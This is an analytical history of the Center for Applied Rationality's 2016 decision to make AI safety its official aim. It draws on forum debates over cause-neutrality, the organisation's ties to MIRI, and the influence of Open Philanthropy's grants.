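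Salamon was not satisfied with the plain statement that CFAR had adopted AI safety as its aim. On 16 December 2016, Zolayvar (2016) raised the issue on Arbital, a website where people could agree or disagree with short claims. LessWrong's copy of the discussion is titled *CFAR should explicitly focus on AI safety*. Salamon replied that she wanted a "wrong question button". Her own formula for CFAR's purpose was "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk". She considered this "totally different" from a focus on AI safety, but had not worked out how to say it clearly and asked for help.

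Another participant, Eric Rogstad, asked whether she meant that the claim was misleading as worded. She answered that it was hard to reply to, and that it led people to argue over whether it was true when she wanted them to ask what it meant and whether there were other options.

The formula sounds contradictory, but it can be read to mean that existential risk is the reason CFAR exists and need not determine what each class teaches. A government may fund pure mathematics because it expects some of the results to be useful one day, and still let mathematicians follow their interests, since they would discover less if they had to justify each theorem by its use. Similarly, CFAR could value rationality because of existential risk and still want its staff to explore the subject freely. Salamon had made a similar point in her deleted clarification, writing that play helps to generate a full art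 of rationality.

But outsiders could not easily check whether CFAR was working this way. CFAR might teach the same class on estimating probabilities whether it was exploring freely or following a plan to produce AI safety researchers. Two weeks after the announcement, Salamon was still asking for help stating the aim.

Timothy Chu's support on Arbital was milder and more practical. He thought a focus on AI risk was worth trying and that the main risk was to CFAR's reputation. If the experiment went badly, the same people could start a new programme under another name, and the public might not remember or care who they were. This made the decision seem easy to reverse, but reversing it that way would sacrifice the openness that other supporters had welcomed.

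## The case for staying cause-neutral or splitting in two

Several people who objected to CFAR's new aim in December 2016 thought AI safety was important. They expected an official cause to harm the teaching of rationality, and some expected it to harm AI safety too. The most thorough critic, a donor who commented under *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, was a lawyer who worked on homelessness, gave money to universal income experiments, and had attended one of the 2011 minicamps.

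### Whether a cause would bias the methods

The lawyer worried most about the methods of rationality, which were young and still changing. If CFAR officially held that AI risk was the most important cause, and its staff worked almost entirely with people in that field and spent their free time with rationalists who mostly agreed, they would be strongly tempted to look for, teach and discuss only the methods that supported the official view. CFAR might then not change its mind when the evidence changed. Worse, in his opinion, students would get the best of the tools that lead people towards AI risk, which might not be the best tools overall.

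The blogger Ozy illustrated the danger with an imaginary "Deworming CFAR", a rationality school whose chosen cause is deworming, the treatment of parasitic worms with cheap tablets. In the passage that a commenter quoted under *Ozy's thoughts on CFAR's mission statement*, the staff might shy away from teaching people to read scientific studies, even if that is an important rationality skill. Or they might run a pilot class, notice that its graduates had become less keen on deworming, and decide that reading studies makes people irrational. In the second case the staff test the class honestly but misread the result, because they judge reasoning by whether it leads to their own conclusion.

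The commenter who quoted the passage agreed that CFAR now ran a higher risk of this mistake, but thought that an organisation unable to pass such a basic test would fail even without a conflict of interest. This overlooks that people often fail basic tests because they have a stake in the answer. CFAR's supporters had themselves used the story of Kahneman's textbook to show that experts ignore what they know.

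A better reply was that if sound reasoning does favour AI risk as a cause, a school that acts as though it doesn't will also distort its teaching. For example, an instructor who wanted to look neutral might drop a good exercise because too many students came out of it worried about AI. But a neutral school can at least let its staff disagree openly about where the reasoning leads.

Others attacked the comparison. One said that the case for deworming depends on having a cheap remedy, whereas nobody has a remedy for AI risk, so people need to reason better about it. The longest reply was probably by Raemon, who posted the link to Ozy's essay on 14 December, according to GreaterWrong (2016), an alternative site for reading LessWrong. He objected that Ozy imagined a rationality school looking for a cause, while Salamon had started with AI risk and wanted a school to help with it. He thought that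 reasoning good enough for AI safety was urgently needed, and that CFAR would develop it faster by working through the details of one problem than by keeping a wide range of people around.

These differences help explain why CFAR chose AI, but they do not make Ozy's pilot class less likely. Staff who believe their cause is urgent have more reason to distrust a lesson that turns students away from it. Salamon's promises to students do not fully address the problem either. She promised to give them all the information they would want, but the bias Ozy described would affect which techniques the staff developed in the first place.

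The lawyer expected a further loss even if the staff stayed honest, because people who put AI first might think in similar ways, and a school that taught only them could learn only from them. A comment by Alyssa Vance under Salamon's announcement illustrates what such a group might miss, although she was not discussing neutrality. She thought people around CFAR didn't practise coming up with ideas enough. A friend from the circle around the investor Peter Thiel had proposed founding a new country by shipping nuclear power plants to Antarctica and melting the ice with heaters. Vance considered this stupid, since the hot air would rise and blow away, but about six months later the friend came up with a profitable business and started it. She couldn't imagine most people around CFAR proposing anything like the Antarctic plan.

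### A field without feedback

The lawyer also thought AI risk was a poor field for testing whether a method works. Anyone, including a layperson, can look up the average temperature to judge progress against global warming. Someone who has spent ten years on nuclear proliferation without securing or preventing a single warhead knows that the work is going badly. People in AI safety have no similar measure. Only technical experts could even try to judge their progress, and if CFAR trained the best of those experts, they might come to see CFAR as a source of wisdom and find it hard to say it had failed.

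A supporter answered that people with a strong enough sense of urgency will work on such problems despite the lack of "obvious feedback loops". Urgency is a good reason to work on AI safety, but it does not help a school tell its good techniques from its bad ones, which is what the lawyer had asked about.

Two other comments weaken the objection more, though neither commenter was answering it. They suggest that a general CFAR had trouble measuring its results too. The_Jaded_One wrote under the announcement that reality gives everybody very sparse feedback on how well they think. Vaniver recalled Salamon describing follow-up talks with alumni, who would list things they had done since the workshop and add that they didn't know whether the workshop had anything to do with them. After many such talks the connection seemed obvious to Salamon, but Vaniver wondered whether she could convey it to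 anyone who had not been there.

Even so, a general school can pick students whose work quickly shows whether the training helped. One sceptic remarked that if CFAR could reliably make people less prone to the planning fallacy, it could earn a fortune teaching the software industry. The remark was meant as a jibe, but it suggests a usable test, because a software company finds out within months whether its projects are finishing closer to schedule. CFAR's supporters had argued that people in AI safety are the best students for developing techniques, since they constantly have to weigh thin evidence. If both points are right, CFAR should develop techniques with people in AI safety and test them on people in other fields, whom it must therefore keep attracting.

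### Who might stay away, and who would stop giving

Some of those people had come because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI. A participant who had greatly enjoyed a workshop that May wrote under Salamon's announcement that this was part of the reason they had gone. They fully supported the rationality project but were very sceptical of much of MIRI's work on AI, though willing to change their mind. They also feared embarrassment, and the reaction they most dreaded when mentioning rationalists was "oh, the basilisk people?", a reference to a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who did not help to create it.

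This participant knew that CFAR and MIRI shared staff and offices, and suspected that CFAR only pretended to be separate. Even so, the formal separation was enough to get them to a workshop. CFAR gave up that advantage when it officially adopted AI safety. Its supporters could fairly reply that students deserved to know its aims, but people like this participant might no longer come.

One reader of the announcement asked whether CFAR was admitting that it could not help people with problems other than AI safety. Another suggested that CFAR, having built a following, was now admitting that AI had been the "endgame all along", and claimed to have expected this for quite some time.

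Some people wanted CFAR to stay cause-neutral for the sake of AI safety, because they worried that the field would lose a broad entry point. One reader described CFAR's role in drawing people to the San Francisco Bay Area as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (existential risk), and expected the new aim to make it harder to attract people this way.

Someone replied that a smaller intake would be fine, and perhaps an improvement, if CFAR selected newcomers more strictly for relevance to AI safety. This works for people whose relevance is visible when they apply. But a broad entry point is useful mainly for people who have not yet thought about AI, and selecting for interest in AI will turn many of them away. Another reader doubted that CFAR had been the main attraction, since many people at the San Francisco meetup had no connection with it, but admitted that this came from a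 "completely unscientific" search of memory.

Three donors described their plans for future giving, though none named a sum. The lawyer wrote that he would probably stop his modest annual donations. The donor who had already stopped giving offered to support a cause-neutral institute more generously than they had ever supported CFAR, and asked anyone who founded one to advertise it in the thread. The third liked the new direction and intended to keep giving.

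These comments contain useful arguments but cannot show how many alumni or donors held each view. The two posts drew well over a hundred comments, but many were on other subjects, some people wrote several, and most of the roughly 500 people CFAR had taught since 2013 cannot have commented. Annoyed donors may also have been more likely to comment than contented ones. On the other hand, readers of LessWrong, a forum that MIRI had run, were probably more comfortable with AI risk than the average workshop participant. A participant who disliked the association might never have applied again, without telling anybody why.

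### Half of CFAR's effort, or all of it

The lawyer was happy for CFAR to run a new series of seminars for people working on AI risk, but he objected to making AI its whole mission. He wrote that if all of CFAR's leaders were obsessed with AI risk, being honest about it was not enough, and CFAR should recruit some leaders who cared about other things. This weakens supporters' argument from honesty for the announcement. If CFAR wasn't neutral, it had to stop presenting itself as neutral, but it could also have become more neutral by changing who ran it.

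When somebody objected that he had listed costs without weighing them against benefits, he replied that special seminars would reduce AI risk, raise morale and let CFAR test its theories on a real problem. Then he asked what CFAR would gain by giving AI researchers all of its effort instead of roughly half. In his example, CFAR could run four seminars a quarter for AI researchers, or two for them and two for the general public. The only gain he could see from the first plan was two more AI seminars. He thought CFAR would lose more than that by missing out on techniques that people with other interests would have invented, so going from half to all would increase AI risk.

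If each AI seminar does *b* units of good under the mixed plan and *c* units under the specialised one, where *c* is smaller because CFAR's methods are worse, then the mixed plan yields 2*b* and the specialised plan 4*c*. Specialising therefore does harm only if *c* is less than half of *b*. The lawyer's claim requires CFAR's methods to lose more than half their value, and he gave no reason to expect so large a loss.

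The calculation overstates the case for specialising, however, because it treats every seminar for AI researchers as equally useful. CFAR would presumably invite the most promising researchers first. If the two extra seminars did only half as much good as the first two, the specialised plan would yield 3*c*, and a loss of just over a third would cancel the gain. Some members of the public might also take up AI safety after a general workshop, which would lower that threshold further. CFAR would get the extra seminars at once, while the damage to its methods would build up over years, so a person who expected dangerous AI soon had more reason to accept the trade.

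The supporter who answered him agreed that he had asked the important question, but said that counting seminars left out the main benefit, which was that a publicly shared aim would help CFAR's staff, supporters and participants coordinate. Ideally they would have "common knowledge" of one another's dedication to AI safety, meaning that all of them are dedicated, all of them know it, all of them know that the others know it, and so on. They could then base their plans on each other's. The supporter thought that people could no longer rely on each other in this way if CFAR went on presenting itself as roughly neutral. The supporter did not try to measure the benefit, but distrusted anyone who was confident that it was small.

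A programmer might be willing to leave a good job for AI safety only if a donor is sure to pay for a year of study, while the donor might be willing to pay only if the programmer is sure to stay in the field. If they don't trust each other, both might hold back. They may both go ahead if they belong to a group whose members are openly committed to the same aim.

The supporter identified a benefit that the lawyer had left out, and the argument is convincing for CFAR's staff. A small team with one aim can decide more easily which opportunities to refuse. According to a commenter in the thread on Ozy's essay, SatvikBeri had also made this point. The argument is much weaker for participants. The lawyer had already accepted seminars for people working on AI risk, and the guests at those seminars would know why the others were there. CFAR could give them a shared aim without making it the aim of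 the whole organisation. And since CFAR was keeping its open workshops, membership in its wider community would not prove that someone was dedicated to AI safety.

The supporter also did not address the lawyer's main worry, which coordination could make worse. If the programmer and the donor rely on everyone's commitment to AI safety, a member who admits doubts about the cause threatens other people's plans. The group then has a practical reason to discourage doubts, in addition to the social one the lawyer described.

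The supporter also suggested that by dropping its neutrality CFAR would show how much it cared about AI safety, and so encourage others to take the cause more seriously. That may be true, but it fits badly with Salamon's promise to spread skill in reasoning rather than CFAR's opinions, since people who take up a cause because an organisation they admire has done so have not reasoned their way to it.

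On balance, the supporter showed that going beyond half could bring real gains, but not that those gains required CFAR to go all the way. CFAR was not planning to go all the way anyway, since Salamon had said that staff would spend about as much time as before on developing the open workshops. In *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Zolayvar (2016) told Arbital users that CFAR had revised its mission "to partly be focused" on AI safety. The lawyer's question of whether CFAR as a whole needed to adopt a cause in order to run more programmes for it applies better to the official aim than to the timetable.

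The two of them did not pursue this. The lawyer thought their disagreement came from their backgrounds. He worked on homelessness and preferred a general focus, while mathematicians and engineers who had worked on AI for years preferred a specialized one. He was also disappointed. He thought the techniques had clearly helped "young, awkward engineers" build a social life and become 10% to 20% more productive, but after the 2011 minicamp he had hoped for rationalist tycoons, Olympians, professors, mayors and DJs, whose visible success would attract more resources for teaching people to think. Five years later he saw some reasonably happy families, an annual holiday party and a couple of research institutes that could not know whether they had succeeded until it was too late.

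A reader who was undecided about the new focus thought this undersold the results. The reader credited the rationality community, and CFAR in particular, with helping start-ups outside AI and several branches of effective altruism, and pointed out that some of those productive engineers were giving their earnings to charity. If the reader was right, these successes also support keeping CFAR general, as the lawyer wanted, because CFAR achieved them before it adopted an official cause.

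### Two organisations

By the end of the exchange, the lawyer believed that separate groups should teach rationality and train AI researchers, because the two jobs got in each other's way. He was not asking CFAR's staff to give up on AI. The supporter had no objection and said that anyone who missed a cause-neutral school could found one. The supporter thought CFAR would probably try to help, but did not know its staff's views.

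Until somebody started a new group, no other organization would be dedicated to teaching general rationality. The commenter orthonormal hoped that a new group would take over the workshops for the educated public if CFAR dropped them, and that CFAR would share what it had learned. Salamon replied that CFAR was working on a course to train instructors and had long encouraged its mentors and alumni to run events themselves. She added that Kaj Sotala seemed to be developing training material for others to use. These efforts would help spread existing techniques, but inventing and testing new techniques is slow work that volunteers with borrowed exercises could not easily do.

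The most developed proposal for a split came from a commenter under the announcement. He was almost certainly owencb, since he mentioned making complaints about the mission statement that match those owencb posted under *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)*. He thought AI safety was important and was glad somebody would work on the thinking it needed. But he feared that students at an AI safety organisation would feel more pressure to accept the community's view of AI without working it out for themselves. He also feared that outsiders would suspect a hidden agenda behind even its general classes, however sincere the teachers were.

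He therefore suggested that CFAR remain a general school and that a new organisation work on reasoning for AI safety. His model was GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. GiveWell had kept its own direction while Open Philanthropy grew out of it into a separate organisation. He wanted the general school to keep CFAR's name, because he thought the name was more valuable there. He expected a split to cause some disruption and loss of cooperation, but perhaps less if CFAR did it early.

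Salamon found the idea interesting but guessed that there wasn't enough money or "staff firepower" for a good general school in CFAR's place. She also thought that CFAR still had an interest in an independent rationality community and should support one itself. The commenter guessed that there were enough resources for both organizations, and expected that even if they were barely sufficient in 2016, they would be ample within a few years. Neither gave a budget. Salamon knew CFAR's finances better, and her doubt was reasonable because a workshop took about a dozen staff and volunteers and CFAR still relied partly on fees. Open Philanthropy had large sums to give away, so its separation from GiveWell is weak evidence about whether a small school could afford to split.

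CFAR's own history is a closer and more discouraging precedent. CFAR had itself split from MIRI, and within four years it had adopted AI safety as its aim. A new general school would have needed its own name and accounts, and leaders who wanted it to stay general. Galef was the obvious candidate to lead it, but she was leaving to run a much smaller project.

One commenter proposed a thought experiment to test the case for a split. Two CFARs start with identical teams and work for two years without sharing anything, one on general rationality and the other on AI safety. Each then writes a curriculum for the other. If the general team's AI safety course turned out better than the specialists' own, specialising would have slowed the research it was meant to speed up. The commenter wanted to know what Salamon expected to happen, since her answer would show how she thought the new focus would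 help.

Owencb also made a more modest suggestion that needed no new organisation. CFAR could keep general rationality as its aim and make AI safety one of its projects, even if its short-term activities stayed almost the same. His draft mission statement described a community with high standards of reasoning, "at least part of which is devoted to reducing existential risk from AI". After reading Salamon's second post, he seems to have moved towards her position. A commenter there, probably Owencb, accepted that an official view on AI has real benefits but was still unsure whether two organisations would be better.

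## Whether the announcement changed CFAR or described it: its ties to MIRI

People who asked CFAR to stay neutral in December 2016 assumed that it had been neutral before. If they were right, the announcement changed CFAR's mission, and earlier students and donors had supported the general school they were promised. If CFAR's leaders had instead wanted to help AI safety all along and were now admitting it, earlier supporters would have reason to feel misled, even if they approved of the aim.

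Zolayvar saw the announcement as a change, writing on Arbital that CFAR's mission had historically been cause-neutral. She worked part-time at CFAR at some point between late 2015 and late 2018. Salamon left the matter open. On 3 December she promised a later post on "the extent to which it is in fact a change", and in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* she headed her history of the mission "How did we come to change?"

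### Shared people, offices and money

The evidence that CFAR and MIRI shared staff is strongest for CFAR's first years. Salamon went from running MIRI's training camps to running CFAR, and at the end of 2012 the two organisations still shared some staff and office space.

MIRI and CFAR had also divided up the work. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI's representative said that for most of its history MIRI had done rationality training and community-building as well as research, but that groups such as CFAR now did the first two. MIRI could therefore stop training people and still benefit from the training. But this does not show that MIRI told CFAR what to teach.

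The only source for the claim that CFAR and MIRI shared staff and offices in 2016 is one commenter, the workshop participant who had come partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI. The participant gave no names, but the claim fits the 2012 arrangement. An instructor who worked full-time at CFAR from October 2015 to October 2018 later wrote that they had paid very little attention to who came and went at MIRI, which they described as much larger. These accounts could both be true if the two organisations shared offices and a few staff but worked separately.

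The evidence about the boards is weaker still. CFAR's staff page lists Salamon as chair of the board and Divia Eden and Zvi Mowshowitz as the other directors. The page is undated, so it does not establish who governed CFAR in December 2016, and a list of CFAR's directors alone does not show whether its board overlapped with MIRI's.

In 2015 MIRI hired CFAR to run the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week course for people who might become AI safety researchers. MIRI covered the program's costs and paid CFAR another $85,000 for its staff's time. MIRI also split the cost of that year's SPARC camp for high-school students with the technology company Cisco.

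MIRI's $85,000 fee was a large sum for CFAR, enough to cover just over two months of running costs, which averaged about $40,000 a month. CFAR's four main workshops that year brought in about $123,000 after expenses, so the fee was about 41% of the combined $208,000. Donations brought in slightly more than this teaching did, so CFAR could have survived without MIRI as a customer, but the loss would have been noticeable.

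### AI programmes before the announcement

The Summer Fellows Program, held for MIRI, lasted 20 days, from 7 to 26 July 2015. If CFAR's four main workshops that year each lasted the standard four and a half days, this one programme took more days than all of CFAR's open courses, which totalled 18. CFAR had about six full-time staff at the time.

The programme also took a good deal of preparation. The staff wrote much new material and tried some of it out on alumni in two short workshops at CFAR's office. One workshop applied the style of reasoning in Yudkowsky's essays to daily life and to problems such as existential risk, and the other applied it to analysing AI risk. That December, CFAR told donors that it had mostly dropped its published goals for 2015 to run the programme. It said the goals had been meant to test whether CFAR could train people who mattered for the world, and that the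 programme was a better test of this.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called the programme "a resounding success" and said it had led directly to "multiple MIRI hires", but he gave no number. Since MIRI had only about six research fellows when CFAR later described it, even two or three hires would have been a large addition. MIRI had benefited from the programme, and CFAR was using Soares's praise to raise money. But he was best placed to know whom MIRI had hired, and Open Philanthropy also understood that the programme had led to hires there.

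The Future of Life Institute, an existential risk charity, paid for another programme. In July 2015 it recommended a grant of $111,757 for CFAR to run a specialised workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students", or about $2,500 per student. This workshop was almost certainly separate from the Summer Fellows Program, though the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* leaves open whether they were the same. MIRI paid for the fellows, the institute did not pay out the grant until 1 September, and in December CFAR still listed the workshop among its plans for the coming year.

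The grant probably paid for "CFAR for ML Researchers", an event for machine learning researchers. A reader asked under *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* what had come of that event and the "Workshop on AI Safety Strategy". The question was fair, since it's much easier to establish that CFAR held them than to say what they achieved.

By the time of the announcement, CFAR had been working on AI safety for at least a year and a half, and it had not hidden this. Salamon advertised the Summer Fellows Program on LessWrong in April 2015 under MIRI's name, and CFAR told its donors about the programme and the fee. Anyone who followed CFAR closely could have learned that it trained people for MIRI, but a newcomer who signed up for an open workshop might well not have known.

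The open workshops are harder to classify. A former staff member recalled in 2021 that from 2015 to 2018 most of CFAR's effort and curriculum was not meant to send people to MIRI. But CFAR did run a few programmes for that purpose, and during its ordinary ones it "kept its eyes out" for promising people who might be interested in MIRI. Suppose a teacher spends four days helping 25 guests with their habits and plans, then invites one gifted mathematician among them to meet MIRI's researchers. The invitation would hardly change the class, since all 25 would have taken the same general course. Even so, a guest who asked whether the workshop was connected with AI safety would deserve to hear about it.

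### The mission in January and in December 2016

In January, Salamon wrote in *Why CFAR's Mission?* that CFAR existed to improve the thinking of people likely to have a useful effect on the world, "via whatever cause areas may be most important". Many staff suspected that AI was one of these areas, so CFAR was "focusing partly" on the field's shortage of talent. She added that CFAR should not push students towards answers it had chosen beforehand.

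Most of the reasoning behind the December decision was already there. To explain why hard problems call for accurate beliefs, Salamon compared three cleaning jobs. Someone with one floor to sweep should hire a good sweeper. Someone with 250 floors needs an energetic person who notices mistakes and gets faster. With 10²⁵ floors, the only hope is to invent a completely new method, which requires an accurate picture of how the world works. She thought the world's most important problems were like the third job, and the one she named was existential risk from AI.

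She also used AI safety as her example in the comments. When a reader asked why CFAR did not concentrate on children, she gave as one reason that adults could contribute sooner. If MIRI hired a well-trained adult now, she wrote, the people thinking about AI safety would become more thoughtful on average, which could improve later research.

Salamon also had a practical reason for working on AI. It was easier to tell whether the Summer Fellows Program had helped AI safety research than whether an ordinary workshop had done the world any good. CFAR could count the researchers MIRI hired, although it could not tell whether their research would make AI safer. The lawyer who later argued that AI safety was a poor field for testing methods was worried about the safety of AI, not the number of hires, so that argument does not contradict Salamon's.

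CFAR's plans for 2016 were nevertheless much broader than the mission it announced at the end of that year. It had split into two teams. Core, under Pete Michaud, was to expand the workshops, while Labs, under Salamon, was to work with smaller numbers of people, mainly those in a position to affect existential risk. Core hoped to add about 1,000 alumni in 2016, almost ten times CFAR's usual intake, and wanted to hire a sales manager to fill the places. In the same appeal, CFAR told donors that better thinking would help whether they worried about existential risk, the million people who die every week, or the slow progress of space travel.

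The expansion did not happen. CFAR's home page listed 909 workshop alumni in total in July 2017, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. That was fewer than CFAR had hoped to add in 2016 alone. Michaud had warned that everything depended on finding an excellent salesperson. Failing to grow gives a small organisation a good reason to become more selective, and this may have contributed to the December decision, although Salamon stresses the need for a clear mission in her posts.

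In January, CFAR had one team that would teach as many people as it could and another that worked mainly on existential risk. In December, it adopted the second team's purpose for the whole organisation and kept the open workshops to support it. The argument hardly changed between the two texts, but the intended audience did. In January, CFAR hoped to attract people such as a malaria researcher with a talent for reasoning, provided that malaria turned out to be important enough. In December, the same researcher was still welcome at an open workshop, but CFAR was no longer looking for them unless they were also an effective altruist reconsidering their career or a serious student of rationality.

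### Salamon's account of her own aims

Salamon has since said that in the earliest discussions, before CFAR existed, she and her colleagues thought of teaching hundreds of thousands or even millions of people through clubs and schools. Yudkowsky tried to write a lesson on the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it) that an organiser with little training could read aloud at a meetup. Salamon recalls that by the 2012 minicamps, the plan had mostly narrowed to small groups of people who might do a great deal of good, through AI safety or in some other way.

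CFAR's public appeals still sounded broader than that. One described a community of "tens of thousands of students, entrepreneurs, researchers" and others who would use rationality to make better decisions for themselves and for the world. A critic later quoted this passage against Salamon. She did not claim that CFAR had ever tried to teach the general public on that scale, so the disagreement was about what CFAR had told people.

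She concedes that CFAR was more open about its interest in AI safety in some years than in others. She remembers a class or two on the subject at the 2012 minicamps, although the timetable in her announcement of those camps listed none. CFAR then dropped the subject from the official programme. AI safety remained a substantial motive for her but not, she thinks, for Galef and some of the others. She says it mostly led her to try to keep control of the organisation and to want the curriculum to include topics such as Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

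Wanting to teach Bayes' theorem is harmless, since it is useful to anyone who reasons about evidence. Keeping control is more serious, because if the director of an officially neutral organisation has a strong view and makes sure she stays in charge, the organisation remains neutral only as long as she wants it to. Colleagues who had joined because it was neutral had no way to protect that neutrality.

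This makes her apology over Smith and Galef easier to understand. In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* she said she had mishandled the mission "in several instances", of which theirs were the most notable. Others had probably also relied on a neutrality she did not fully share. She blamed poor planning, which may be right about her intentions, but someone trying to keep control of an organisation for the sake of a cause has at least some idea of where she wants it to go.

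The same apology counts against the idea that CFAR's neutrality was only a front. Two of the four founders were sincere about it, and one of them was president until the end of 2016. A former colleague also remembers various employees and workshop staff over the years who worked largely, or even mainly, to make people in general more rational. Participants' impressions of CFAR depended on which staff member they talked to.

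### What would separate the two readings

If CFAR's mission changed in December 2016, the share of its time and money spent on AI safety should have been small before then and clearly larger afterwards. If the announcement only admitted an existing aim, that share should have stayed about the same. A supporter suggested a third possibility at the time, that the announcement refined an old goal by optimising it for AI risk. This supporter had heard CFAR say at a 2014 conference for effective altruists that it looked for capable, rational and altruistic people and brought them together so that they would pick up these qualities from one another. If the supporter was right, the share should have risen in steps.

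CFAR published no figures for staff time by cause. The lawyer's phrase "roughly half our efforts" was his own way of describing the mixed plan he preferred, and nobody should take it for a measurement. The workshop counts in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, together with what CFAR told its donors about 2015, give a rough substitute:

| Year | Main workshops | Programmes for people in or near AI safety |
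|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 | None listed |
| 2015 | 4 | Three-week Summer Fellows Program and two short preparatory workshops |
| 2017 | 8 | One workshop for MIRI researchers |

The last column may be incomplete, because the timeline concentrates on the main workshops. CFAR also seems to have published no annual review for 2016, the year it made the decision. In the available records, the largest turn towards AI came in 2015, when the number of open workshops fell by more than half. CFAR also gave other reasons for that fall, including work on its internal systems. CFAR's work looks more general in the year after the announcement than in 2015.

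In 2021 an outsider described CFAR as about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI, and Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. The two organisations ran joint workshops for computer scientists during those years. If she was right, the larger shift came well after the announcement, when recruiting for MIRI began to take up most of CFAR's effort in about 2018.

American charities list their directors and the spending on their largest programmes in an annual tax return, Form 990, so comparing CFAR's and MIRI's returns could show whether they shared directors. The returns could not show how much of the spending on an open workshop went into looking for future AI researchers. CFAR's admissions records would reveal more. If, in 2013 or 2014, CFAR regularly gave places or financial aid to applicants interested in AI over equally able applicants who were not, the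 school was less neutral than it appeared, whatever its classes taught.

The evidence so far best fits the view that AI safety took up a rising share of CFAR's work. It was Salamon's motive from the start, became a large part of the work in 2015, and became the official aim in December 2016. The announcement did change something, because it withdrew the assurance that CFAR would serve whichever cause proved most important. How far earlier supporters could feel misled depends on when they gave. A donor in December 2015 could read about the fee from MIRI and the plans for training AI researchers before giving. In 2013, donors had little more than CFAR's general promises to go on, and could easily have missed that the director already had a strong view about which problem mattered most.

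## Whether funders drove the change: the Open Philanthropy grants

CFAR's income more than doubled in 2016, the year it made AI safety its official aim. Most of the increase came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gave $304,000 in May for the SPARC summer camp and $1,035,000 in July. Salamon announced the new aim five months later. The timing raises the suspicion that CFAR adopted the cause its biggest funder wanted.

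### What the July 2016 grant paid for

Very little of the July grant was specifically for AI. Open Philanthropy intended $915,000 of the two-year grant for CFAR's workshops and for improving CFAR as an organisation. The other $120,000 was for EuroSPARC, a free eight-day camp in Europe for about 20 students.

CFAR planned to spend $627,500 in the first year and $407,500 in the second. Each year's budget included $360,000 for organisational improvements, which made up 70% of the whole grant. CFAR wanted to raise salaries, hire an executive assistant and someone to run operations, outsource its accounting, and free its senior staff from selling workshop places. The first year's budget also covered EuroSPARC and $100,000 for workshop scholarships. The remaining $47,500 a year was half the cost of a new employee who would divide their time between CFAR and SPARC.

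CFAR badly needed the money, which gave it strong reason to care what Open Philanthropy thought. The grant was larger than CFAR's income for 2015, which was $905,671 according to the tax returns that the news organisation ProPublica publishes. CFAR ended that year with assets of about $121,000, enough for seven weeks at the rate it was spending. Its winter fundraiser had gone rather badly, and Open Philanthropy doubted that any other donor would pay for organisational improvements on this scale.

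CFAR said in its grant proposal that without the grant it would mainly try to expand the workshop programme, and its executives would spend much of their time selling places. This was close to the plan it had given donors the previous December, when it hoped to add about 1,000 alumni in a year. With a grant to cover salaries, CFAR could instead choose a few students and teach some of them for free, without having to appeal to people with all sorts of interests to fill a thousand places. Applicants tend to exaggerate the difference a grant will make, but the proposal is the most direct evidence that the money affected CFAR's direction.

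### Two different interests

Open Philanthropy distinguished its reason for the grant from CFAR's. It wrote that its "primary interest" in the workshops was that they brought people into effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it, while CFAR was "particularly interested in growing the talent pipeline" for work on AI risk. A talent pipeline is the route by which people hear of a field, train for it and find jobs in it.

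Open Philanthropy also worked on AI risk, so its interests overlapped with CFAR's. It made the grant partly because CFAR had already had some success in drawing talented people to causes that effective altruists favoured, particularly AI risk. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* (2016), a shorter account from Open Philanthropy's largest funding partner, mentions CFAR's interest in AI talent and calls AI risk "a focus area of the Open Philanthropy Project". CFAR's staff almost certainly knew that their funder welcomed work on AI.

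Open Philanthropy also welcomed other work. It gave three examples of what CFAR's workshops might have achieved: the founding of the Future of Life Institute, the hiring of researchers at MIRI, and the success of Wave, a start-up that made it cheaper to send money abroad. Wave's founder said CFAR had influenced that success.

Open Philanthropy also had serious reservations. It thought CFAR's management and operations were below the standard it normally expected, and it had seen only limited improvement in two years, with the possible exception of the 2015 Summer Fellows Program. It wanted more people with experience in AI or machine learning to work on AI risk, but feared that CFAR would mainly attract people without that background, and it was "highly uncertain" how valuable such people would be.

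Open Philanthropy had also changed its mind about MIRI. When it decided on the grant, it guessed that helping MIRI recruit researchers might be quite valuable. It then evaluated MIRI and arrived at a "substantially lower estimate", though it remained unsure. CFAR's staff knew this because they reviewed the text before publication, so recruiting more researchers for MIRI would have been a strange way to try to please Open Philanthropy. Yet from 2018, according to CFAR's *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019), about a third of CFAR's staff time went to AI workshops that it ran with MIRI.

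The announcement matches the funder's wishes more closely. Salamon's list of the people CFAR would serve began with students and researchers in AI and machine learning, whom Open Philanthropy had feared CFAR would fail to attract. Next came students connected with effective altruism who were choosing careers, the funder's main interest. This overlap could suggest that she wrote the list with Open Philanthropy in mind, though CFAR had won money for a workshop for AI students a year before the July grant, and the last group, the "rationality geeks", matches nothing Open Philanthropy had asked for.

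### The conditions for renewal

Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant if CFAR became better run. It wanted CFAR to:

- publish measures of its impact, especially of significant changes in its alumni's plans;
- improve its accounting and financial reports;
- send quarterly updates to supporters and quarterly accounts to its board, and put annual reviews and plans on its website;
- raise money more competently, with a better donor database, closer relations with its top donors, and open houses.

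Open Philanthropy might also renew the grant if CFAR achieved something else of great value. None of the conditions required CFAR to adopt a cause. However, two of the six sets of questions that Open Philanthropy planned to ask later were about AI: whether CFAR's programmes had led to new hires at MIRI, and whether groups working on AI risk had found staff or donors through CFAR. This gave CFAR a reason to produce those results, even if Open Philanthropy never asked it to.

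A milestone in CFAR's proposal may help explain the timing of the announcement. CFAR promised to publish, within a year of the grant, "an explicit model of our mission" and of how it planned to achieve it. Salamon's posts and the mission statement appeared five months into that year. The open house on the weekend of the first post also resembles the donor events that CFAR had promised. The grant therefore gave CFAR a reason and a deadline to state its mission publicly, but it did not determine the content. CFAR had drawn up the milestones itself, after consulting MIRI's staff, who had been through a similar reorganisation.

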